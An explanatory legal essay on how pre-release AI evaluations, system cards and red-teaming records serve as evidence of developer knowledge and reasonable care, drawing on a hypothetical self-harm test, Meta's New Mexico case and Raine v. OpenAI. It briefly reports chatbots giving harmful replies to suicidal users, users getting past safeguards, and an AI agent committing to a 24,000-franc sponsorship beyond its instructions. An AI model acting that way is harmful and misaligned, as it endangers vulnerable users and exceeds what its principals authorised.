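# Pre-release safety evaluations as evidence in AI liability and regulation

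## What pre-release evaluations are and how the law comes to use them

A pre-release evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold up, run before the developer offers the model to users. Developers run these tests to decide whether and how to release a model, but the tests also leave dated records. Those records can become evidence when a person harmed by a chatbot sues its maker, when a state attorney general accuses the company of misleading the public, or when a regulator checks whether it obeyed an AI safety statute. Failed tests can help show that the developer knew about a danger, and careful testing can help the developer show that it took reasonable care. US courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI models, so lawyers on both sides still reason mostly from older rules about other products.

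### What developers test, and who runs the tests

Capability evaluations measure how much dangerous help a model could give someone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a 2024 taxonomy from an industry body of large AI developers, places them before the developer adds safeguards. Testers may train the model further or connect it to extra software to find the upper limit of what it can do. In a related method, the uplift study, one group of people has the model, another has only web search, and researchers compare how far each gets with, for example, the steps for synthesising a pathogen. Safeguard evaluations come later, with the protections switched on. Testers try to extract harmful material, often through red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail.

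Behaviour tests examine how a model treats people in conversation, and they bear most directly on suits over harm to users. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a behaviour test in which Anthropic's policy experts write a persona for an imaginary user, with goals and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user over a long conversation, and Anthropic grades the whole exchange against a rubric.

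Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% (±14 points) of these conversations about suicide and self-harm when testers used the API (the interface that other businesses build on) without a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, which has a system prompt, the figure was 94% (±7 points). Both tests used the same underlying model, and neither included the live monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. In a lawsuit, the relevant figure would depend on how the injured person reached the model.

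Scores also depend on how hard the test is. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its tests for users under 18, which cover self-harm among other things, concentrate on difficult cases and do not estimate how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that tests often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

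Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also used outside evaluators, whose input contributed to its risk judgments and launch decision. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under agreements with developers.

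A jury may well trust an outside evaluator's result more than the company's own, but a lawyer would want to know the terms on which the evaluator worked. Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. It adds that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

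### One failed test, from log to system card

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on 1 April. On 3 March a tester runs 200 simulated conversations with users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and the chatbot replies harmfully in 12 of them. There are real documents like the ones such a test would produce.

The testing software saves a log of the 200 transcripts, the score for each, the settings, the time of the run and the model version. A court could use the log to establish what the chatbot did and when, but the log is weaker evidence of what people at the developer knew. If the run was automatic and nobody opened the 12 bad transcripts, an injured person might be able to show only constructive knowledge, which is awareness the law attributes to a developer because a careful one would have had it. A developer could also sometimes use the recorded version to answer that the model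 that failed never reached the public. Anthropic, for example, takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

On 10 March the tester's team sends an internal report to the head of safety. The team gives a failure rate of 6%, notes that nine of the 12 failures came late in long conversations, and recommends a fix and a retest. The report is evidence of actual knowledge, meaning that the developer was in fact aware of the risk, and it shows who was told and when.

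Occasionally a company publicly establishes such a date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that tests of Astra, then unreleased, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The announcement would make it very hard for OpenAI to argue later that it was unaware of the possibility, though it does not prove that Astra had those capabilities.

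On 17 March a release committee meets. The minutes record that members discussed a three-week delay, that one objected to launching without a retest, and that the majority chose to launch on time with new wording in the system prompt. Of the four documents, the minutes could do the company the most damage, because they show which precautions were available and why the company turned one down. If the committee had instead ordered the retest and waited for a good result, the minutes could have been the company's best defence, because they would show that it found a problem and dealt with it.

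OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes a real procedure of this kind. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Staff compile automated test results into a Capabilities Report. They also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, so a later investigator should be able to find a named decision-maker and the advice that person received.

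The procedure, however, covers only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, so 12 failed self-harm conversations would not trigger it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the procedure may also change soon.

The chatbot goes on sale on 1 April with a system card. If the card says the chatbot replied appropriately in 94% of difficult self-harm tests, it is accurate, and the company can cite it as a disclosure. If the card instead describes the chatbot as safe for people in distress, the log and the internal report contradict it. Real cards mostly fall between these two. Fable 5.1's reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch and wrote that the change "partially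 mitigated" the weakness. Either side could use that passage, because it shows that Anthropic found the problem and responded to it, but also that it admitted the response fell short.

A report's emphasis can be disputed even when it discloses all the facts. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research centre Simula, accepted that Anthropic had disclosed a decline in how those earlier models handled self-harm risks, but objected that it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

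Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after releasing it, and OpenAI revised some of Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test. Anyone who relies on a card in court needs the version that was current on the relevant date.

The most capable models also require a report for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, calls it a Model Report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Transparency Report under California law. OpenAI also justifies in writing why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This list could be important evidence, because if one of the conditions occurs after release, a regulator can identify the date from which OpenAI, by its own account, had reason to reconsider.

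### Private suits for injury

An injured person, or the family of someone who died, sues under tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs. The usual claim is negligence. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury. Each point must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that developers owe this duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk.

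Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do, and they generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a defendant who followed industry custom can still be found negligent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugboats had one, but the court found the tugboat at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already carry legal weight as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

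Product liability is a separate set of rules for those who make and sell products. A claimant may allege a design defect, meaning that the product's design, rather than a flaw in one copy, makes it unreasonably dangerous. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger; some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant may also allege that the maker failed to warn of a risk. Either way, the court must first accept that the software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and his co-authors thought the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

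Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Twelve bad replies in a test do not prove that a bad reply led to a particular death, so the claimant will also need the actual conversation. Test records still help, perhaps before trial. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that people harmed by AI may not realise that it played a part, and that evaluations and similar records can help them trace the cause and decide whether to sue.

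A claimant can also ask for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A common ground is conscious disregard, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. Many states require clear and convincing evidence for this, a standard between preponderance and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. California law also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company had the necessary state of mind. In the imaginary case, much would therefore depend on who received the report of 10 March and who sat on the committee a week later.

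Claimants obtain such papers through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath and send subpoenas to third parties, including outside evaluators. Privilege, a rule that lets a party withhold certain documents from a court or opponent, mainly protects confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice, so it would rarely cover an ordinary test log. However, parties settle most viable tort claims before judgment, so a claimant's lawyers may read a developer's test records without the public seeing them.

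### Suits by state attorneys general

Every US state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. In a typical deception case, the attorney general must prove, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, that the company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that mattered to them. The state generally does not have to prove harm or intent to deceive, although some states require proof of a knowing or wilful violation before a court can impose penalties.

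Unlike a tort plaintiff, the attorney general of a state where the imaginary chatbot is on sale could act before any user was injured, by comparing the company's advertising with the internal report. Attorneys general can usually also demand documents during an investigation, before they file a suit. The Federal Trade Commission has similar powers over deceptive claims, and NTIA notes that the commission used them in 2015 against sellers of phone apps that supposedly detected skin cancer by algorithm.

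### Enforcement of AI safety statutes

A developer violates an AI safety statute by failing to do what it requires, such as publishing certain test results or following its own safety framework. The government need not prove an injury. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the state's frontier AI law, and the ordinary civil standard of proof applies. In the European Union, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The defendant may also differ. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company responsible for the European code.

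These laws target very large harms, so the 12 failed conversations would probably fall outside them. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to comply with both, covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people. A separate California law on companion chatbots does require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The focus on large harms also affects private suits. Courts often treat a breach of statute as strong evidence of negligence, but only if the statute is meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. A family suing over a suicide would therefore gain little by proving that the developer had filed a defective report on cyberattack risks.

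## What a test result shows about what the developer knew

In a suit over an injury or a misleading statement, a failed test is useful mainly as evidence of what the developer knew and when. The amount of knowledge a claimant must prove depends on the type of claim. A family suing for negligence may only need to show that a careful company would have anticipated the danger, while punitive damages require proof of more than that.

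### The kinds of knowledge that different claims require

The table lists five terms that lawyers use, roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| Term | What the claimant must show | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | A reasonable company could have anticipated this general kind of harm | Negligence |
| Constructive knowledge | A careful company would have found out about the risk | Negligence, many failure-to-warn claims, some deception laws |
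| Actual knowledge | People at the company were in fact aware of the risk | Fraud, and civil penalties in some states |
| Wilful blindness | The company believed that the risk very probably existed and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Claims that otherwise require actual knowledge |
| Conscious disregard | The company was aware of a serious risk and went ahead | Punitive damages |

Foreseeability and constructive knowledge are easy to confuse. Foreseeability concerns a future event, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, while constructive knowledge concerns an existing fact, such as a 6% failure rate that any competent test would have found.

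Constructive knowledge can satisfy some statutes that appear to require actual knowledge. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, covers misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly". The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Appendix Chapter 25* (2022), a set of sample jury instructions, illustrates the word with a dealer that sold a car repaired after a crash as a "new demonstrator". The dealer acted knowingly if it was aware that the description was misleading, or if it should have been aware "by using reasonable diligence".

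Under the same law, the state can collect penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, but only if the conduct was wilful, Newsday (2026) reported. *Willful conduct* (2022), the New Mexico Supreme Court's model instruction, defines wilful conduct as deliberately doing something "with knowledge that harm may result". Under that definition, a company can act wilfully without believing that harm is likely.

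The type of knowledge also matters. The claimant in an injury suit needs to prove that the company knew of the danger, while the state in a deception case needs to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading. An internal report of a 6% failure rate does not by itself prove that the company knew an advertisement was misleading. Ideally, a lawyer would show that the same people had seen both the report and the advertisement.

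### Ford's crash tests

Lawyers used manufacturers' own tests in this way long before chatbots existed. The best-known example is Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co., which a California appeal court decided in 1981. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

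Ford crash-tested prototypes and production Pintos. At about 21 miles per hour, the fuel tank ruptured and leaked, while some modified versions passed. According to the court, changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in rear collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford engineer testified that the company's top managers approved production knowing that the tank was weak and that cheap fixes existed.

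The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford argued on appeal that the evidence did not establish malice or senior management's responsibility. The court disagreed, holding that conscious disregard of public safety was enough for punitive damages and that Ford knew from its crash tests that the car exposed people to serious injury or death.

The tests were persuasive partly because they resembled the accident. In both, a rear impact ruptured the car's tank. Chatbot tests seldom resemble an injured user's conversation so closely, and it is often less clear who in the company understood the results.

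### From a failed test to a knowing release

The argument in Grimshaw has five premises, and a claimant suing an AI developer would need similar ones:

1. The developer ran the test.
2. The test revealed a risk.
3. Someone with authority learned of the risk.
4. The injury was of the kind that the test revealed.
5. The developer released the model anyway.

A log will usually settle whether the developer ran the test. If outsiders ran it, the claimant must also connect them to the developer. Courts generally attribute to a company what its agents learn while doing the job it gave them, so a hired red-teamer's findings will often count as the developer's knowledge. A university group's published paper, by contrast, is evidence only of what a careful developer would have found, unless someone at the developer read it.

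Whether a result revealed a risk depends on how the testers produced it. A 60% failure rate in red-teaming shows that people who try hard can often get past the safeguards. A developer might know this and still have little idea how often a distressed teenager who is not trying to get past them will receive a harmful reply. The claimant needs to specify which of these facts the developer knew.

The third premise, that someone with authority learned of the risk, is often the hardest to prove from documents alone. New Mexico's suit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides an example. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal chat from October 2020 in which a Meta employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults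 and minors. The message proves that one employee believed this, but not that any executive did.

The other concerns Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Storyboard18, a business news site, reported, citing Reuters, that internal documents in the court file showed him approving minors' access to AI companions despite safety staff's warnings that the chatbots could enable sexual or romantic interactions. If a claimant proved that account, nobody could seriously dispute that a person with authority knew of the risk. Meta's lawyers accused the state's prosecutors of cherry-picking evidence, according to Newsday.

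Both sides will also argue about how broadly to describe the injury. A claimant will say that the test and the injury both involved self-harm. The developer may reply that its test measured whether the chatbot gave out information about methods, while the user's family complains that it encouraged his despair over several weeks. In the imaginary test described earlier, nine of the 12 failures came late in long conversations, so the test would be strong evidence in a suit over a long conversation but weaker in one over a single reply. The distinction could matter in suits such as Raine v. OpenAI, in which parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide and OpenAI denies responsibility.

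The word "anyway" in the last premise can also mislead. A developer may release a model unchanged after a failed test, or it may change the system prompt, retest and then release. In both cases it knew about the original failure. If it made a fix, the dispute is over whether it had good reason to think the fix worked. A successful retest would be strong evidence that it did. An untested change would make the developer's case much weaker, especially if one of its staff had asked for a retest.

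A developer can also learn of a danger from a test run after release. The claimant would then have to show that the developer kept offering the model without adequate changes, and would date the developer's knowledge from that test rather than from the launch.

### The chatbot that Meta did not launch

This reasoning can be applied to real red-teaming figures from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued the company in December 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about dangers to children on its platforms. An expert witness later presented results from Meta's internal red-teaming of a chatbot product, dated 6 June 2025. The failure rates were 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a group of topics that included sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. Meta responded that these tests were why it never launched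 the product.

If Meta's answer is correct, the argument that it knowingly released an unsafe chatbot fails at the last premise, because a chatbot that never reached the public could not have hurt anyone outside the company. The figures would then be evidence of care, because Meta would have found a serious problem and held the product back.

The test results would still be evidence of what the developer knew. A company that says it cancelled a product because of a test cannot also say it was unaware of the result. By June 2025, at least some people at Meta knew that one of its chatbots failed in most red-team tests on child sexual exploitation. That knowledge does not hurt Meta in a dispute about the cancelled product, because Meta acted on it.

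The June results could hurt Meta in a dispute about another product. Suppose Meta was offering a second chatbot at the time, with the same underlying model and similar safeguards. A claimant could argue that the June results gave Meta reason to test the second chatbot too. If Meta did so and found a low failure rate, it would have a good answer. If it did nothing, the claimant could argue that Meta had constructive knowledge, and perhaps that it showed conscious disregard if senior managers had seen the results and understood that they probably applied to both products. The claimant would have to prove that the two chatbots were alike, since a different model or a stronger filter could make the June figures irrelevant.

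Meta's explanation also needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be a record from soon after 6 June in which a manager stops the launch and gives the test results as the reason. If the records instead showed that Meta dropped the product for commercial reasons, the tests would be much weaker evidence that it took care.

### What the verdict and judgment rested on

Meta lost the case, but the verdict does not show that the chatbot figures proved anything about what Meta knew. The jury trial, which ended on 24 March 2026, concerned what Meta had told the public about its social media platforms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety*, the jury considered whether specific statements by the head of Instagram, Meta's global head of safety and Zuckerberg had misled users. Jurors also went through a list of things Meta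 had allegedly failed to disclose, including problems with enforcing its ban on users under 13, the prevalence of posts about teenage suicide, and its algorithms' role in promoting harmful material.

The jury found that Meta had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and in unconscionable ones, meaning that it had taken gross advantage of children's inexperience. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the jury found Meta's conduct wilful and counted 37,500 violations on the first claim, with a similar finding on the second. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. If the judge used the state's model definition of wilful conduct, the jury must have concluded that Meta knew harm might result.

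The number of violations is weaker evidence of what Meta knew. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The state had put the number of teenage users at 208,700 and asked for about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). One juror told reporters that the jury's lower figure was a compromise. Meta, which had argued that it disclosed the risks and never promised perfect safety, said it would appeal.

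A second phase, before Judge Bryan Biedscheid without a jury, dealt with whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly"; the older, judge-made version of the claim does not. In August 2026 Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment and to change how its platforms work for five years. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million, as the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) notes. (A separate New Mexico case led to an order for $25 billion in October over Facebook's privacy and content moderation claims, as described in Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).)

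The judge's findings on knowledge drew heavily on Meta's own research, although he did not mention the red-teaming figures. An internal document from June 2019 came closest to an evaluation. It described a test in which Meta's staff found that the recommendation system suggested similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts. It also reported that 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020 explained why teenagers' developing brains left them vulnerable.

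All of this research concerned platforms already in use, so the state did not need to connect an unreleased version to a released one. It could point to a dated document and to what Meta offered afterwards. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court credited Meta with significant safety improvements during the lawsuit, but Meta was still found liable.

A developer can know of a risk before scientists agree about its size. If an employee writes that a feature may harm teenagers, a careful company would investigate the concern, even if the employee later turns out to be wrong. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Their testimony was partly about causation, but it also supports the argument that Meta could hardly have known of a harm that was not yet established. The judge found that the experts had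 looked at too little of the evidence.

On chatbots, the judge relied on foreseeability. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evaded its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they also misused its chatbots. He held that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He did not need a failure rate to find this, because experience with teenagers on other Meta products was enough. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots.

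### Rare failures among a billion users

In the New Mexico red-teaming results, the chatbot failed more often than not, but even a rare failure can produce many dangerous replies if enough people use the chatbot. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, and a billion people each have one conversation with it, the developer should expect about 100,000 dangerous replies, though not all of them will lead to an injury.

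A test of 200 representative conversations would probably miss the problem, with a 98% chance of showing no failures. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that ran only the small test might honestly be unaware of the risk, while one that ran 300,000 conversations and saw 30 failures could predict the total number of failures quite well without knowing who would be affected.

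In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguished between knowing that an activity will injure someone and knowing that a particular act will injure a particular person. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost certain that some workers will die, but few people would say that it kills them intentionally. Simons argued that such statistical knowledge is usually less blameworthy than knowledge about an individual. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law, similarly suggests limiting intent based on near-certainty of harm to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or to someone in a small group.

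Good statistics alone would therefore be unlikely to make a developer liable for intentional harm. But the developer would have actual knowledge of a risk, and the scale of the expected harm would make it harder to justify refusing an inexpensive precaution. Although Ford did not know which Pinto would burn, it lost because it knew the tank was dangerous and had rejected inexpensive repairs.

The developer's position changes again if it learns about an individual. If a monitoring system flags a user who has described a suicide plan and an employee reads the alert, the developer knows about that particular person and can no longer rely on such conversations being rare in general.

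### A report that no executive read

If the report of 10 March, with its 6% failure rate, went no further than the head of safety, that would probably not help the company much in an ordinary negligence suit. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the tester's knowledge may be enough to show that the company knew.

It is harder to prove what a developer knew when each employee knows only some of the relevant facts. One might know that the chatbot fails in long conversations, while another knows that most teenage users have long conversations. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a criminal case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. The court reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and should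 not escape responsibility by doing so.

Other courts have refused to establish a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees knew. In United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), a civil fraud case, another federal appeals court rejected this use of collective knowledge out of concern that a company could be liable for fraud even if no single employee knew enough to commit it. A claimant who can combine documents from several teams may therefore have a good case for negligence but still be unable to prove fraud.

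Punitive damages in California also require that an officer, director or managing agent had the necessary state of mind, or authorised or ratified the conduct. In White v. Ultramar (1999), the California Supreme Court described managing agents as employees who, whatever their job title, have substantial independent authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. The court found that a manager responsible for eight convenience stores qualified because she had broad discretion over how they operated.

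By that standard, a tester who only ran the 200 conversations would almost certainly not be a managing agent. A head of safety who wrote the company's release criteria, or who could block a launch, might be. If the head of safety could only make recommendations, the claimant would probably need to show that the report or its substance reached the release committee. The minutes of 17 March would help the claimant, because they show that the majority heard a colleague object to launching without a retest and so could not easily claim ignorance.

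### A test that the developer chose not to run

A developer might try to avoid learning about a risk by not testing for it. The US Supreme Court considered a comparable tactic in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case. A company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Where that rule applies, a wilfully blind defendant is treated as if it had actual knowledge.

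Proving both conditions against an AI developer would depend on internal communications. Suppose that an earlier model often failed in long conversations about self-harm, and a researcher proposes testing its successor for the same weakness. A manager replies that the new model almost certainly has the problem and that the company should not create a record of it. This reply would be strong evidence of wilful blindness. The evidence would be much weaker if the manager had postponed the test because the team was busy with a more urgent one. If nobody had thought of the test, there would be no wilful blindness.

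If a developer never ran a test, a claimant could still allege constructive knowledge, meaning that the developer should have known the result. A company that skips a cheap, standard test has trouble arguing that a careful developer would not have known what it would show. New Mexico's definition of "knowingly", for example, can cover a company that failed to use reasonable diligence. Not testing therefore gives a developer little protection against negligence or deception claims. It may give more protection against punitive damages, because a careless company that never suspected a danger has not consciously disregarded it.

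### Failures that are foreseeable only as a class

Developers can also answer the charge that they knew by accepting that language models sometimes fail, but arguing that nobody could have predicted the particular output that caused the injury. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI system carrying out a long task by itself may choose steps that neither its user nor its developer asked for, which makes it harder for courts to find the foreseeability and intent they normally look for. They propose that courts instead examine features of the system, for example by treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the care people took.

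When a developer argues that it could not have foreseen a specific failure, the usual reply is that courts can describe the danger more generally. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) attributes to the legal scholar Anat Lior the view that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even when specific instances are not. This fits ordinary negligence law, in which a claimant normally need not show that the defendant foresaw exactly how the injury would happen. Pre-release tests strengthen the argument by replacing a vague class, such as "AI failures", with a narrow one, such as harmful replies late in conversations about suicide. A developer that has measured failures in the narrow class cannot plausibly call the next one unforeseeable.

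Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide fault among the people involved. One of his examples is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer could foresee that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but that alone does not determine how much of the loss should fall on the developer and how much on a user who left an agent to negotiate while he slept. Yao wants courts to study the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

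The objection is sound and limits what a test result can prove, but the result is still relevant. Suppose two users receive the same harmful reply from the same chatbot, one after describing his distress and the other after spending three hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The developer's test records, and so its knowledge, are the same in both cases. A jury could still assign a larger share of the fault to the second user, but it might not assign him all of it because, as the New Mexico judge held, a developer should expect some people to misuse a chatbot.

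## What testing shows about reasonable care and product defects

A developer can know about a risk without being at fault. Carmakers know that some people will die in their cars, but that alone does not make them liable for every death. A claimant who has proved what a developer knew must also show a problem with something the company did, such as its testing, its choice of design or what it told users. In Raine v. OpenAI, the best-known suit over a chatbot and a suicide, both sides can use many of the same test records to argue these points.

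### When it is negligent to skip a precaution

A claimant in a negligence suit must prove a breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts sometimes explain this standard with Judge Learned Hand's formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

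In the imaginary case described earlier, a chatbot replied harmfully in 12 of 200 test conversations with suicidal users, and a committee refused a three-week delay to fix it. Suppose the delay would have cost $2 million and the fix would have halved the failures. If 10,000 users a year have such conversations, a 6% failure rate means 600 of them would receive harmful replies. If one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to a death, the fix would have prevented 0.3 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death, it was worth $3 million in its first year, so refusing it was negligent. But if only one harmful reply in 10,000 leads to a death, the fix was worth $300,000 in that year, and the decision is much easier to defend.

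The 6% comes from the test, but none of the other numbers do. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers argue about each part of it. The developer would say that the real failure rate was lower because its testers chose unusually difficult conversations. The claimant would point to the internal report, in which the developer's staff recommended a fix. Without that report, the claimant might have to pay an expert to identify a precaution and show that it was practical.

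### The dispute over GPT-4o's testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC prepared in October 2025, alleges negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took care.

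The parents allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event. They say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming. They attribute the one-week figure to unnamed "reports".

OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also said that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The company added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted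 selectively from his chats.

Both sides can use OpenAI's published records. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Outsiders therefore began testing about two months before the launch, which helps OpenAI because the allegation about a single week cannot be true of all the testing. But red-teaming also continued for more than a month after the public received the model, which helps the parents. The red-teamers worked with versions from different stages of training, so a reassuring result from March might not apply to the version that OpenAI released in May.

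The parents also need to show which tests OpenAI cut short. They cite an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the process was "squeezed", but that team evaluates catastrophic risks. A jury could accept that OpenAI rushed those evaluations and still have no evidence that it rushed any tests on self-harm.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its GPT-4o scorecard, which it published in August 2024, nearly three months after launch. The scorecard rates severe dangers such as help with biological threats, so a good rating is no evidence of how the model treated a suicidal teenager. The mental health tests OpenAI mentioned in its answer would be much more relevant. A jury would want to know when OpenAI ran them, on which version, how long the conversations were and what counted as a pass.

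### Perfect scores on single prompts

The parents' most specific criticism is that OpenAI built a product for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated questions, which they argue produced an "illusion of perfect safety scores". According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions, in which testers sent one harmful message and recorded the reply. When OpenAI later tested the model in conversations with several exchanges, they say, its score fell to 73.5%. The parents draw both figures from the system card for GPT-5, a later model.

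The drop is real evidence, but it does not measure the effect of longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company deliberately made the newer test harder and expected lower scores, because its recent models already scored nearly perfectly on the older one. The two tests therefore differ in difficulty as well as length. To isolate the effect of length, testers would need to give the same version of the model the same requests at the beginning and end of long conversations.

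OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, 15 months after GPT-4o's launch and four months after Adam's death, so it cannot show what the company knew at either time. The score also may not describe the version Adam used. OpenAI noted that its comparison scores came from the latest versions of models already in use. In the spring of 2025, it had withdrawn an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o and changed the system prompt.

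Even so, the newer test weakens OpenAI's claim of thorough testing if the tests that GPT-4o passed were like the older one. OpenAI described the conversations in the newer test as representative of those people have with its products. If they are, the company had found a more realistic way to test the model, and the parents can ask why it did not test it that way before the launch.

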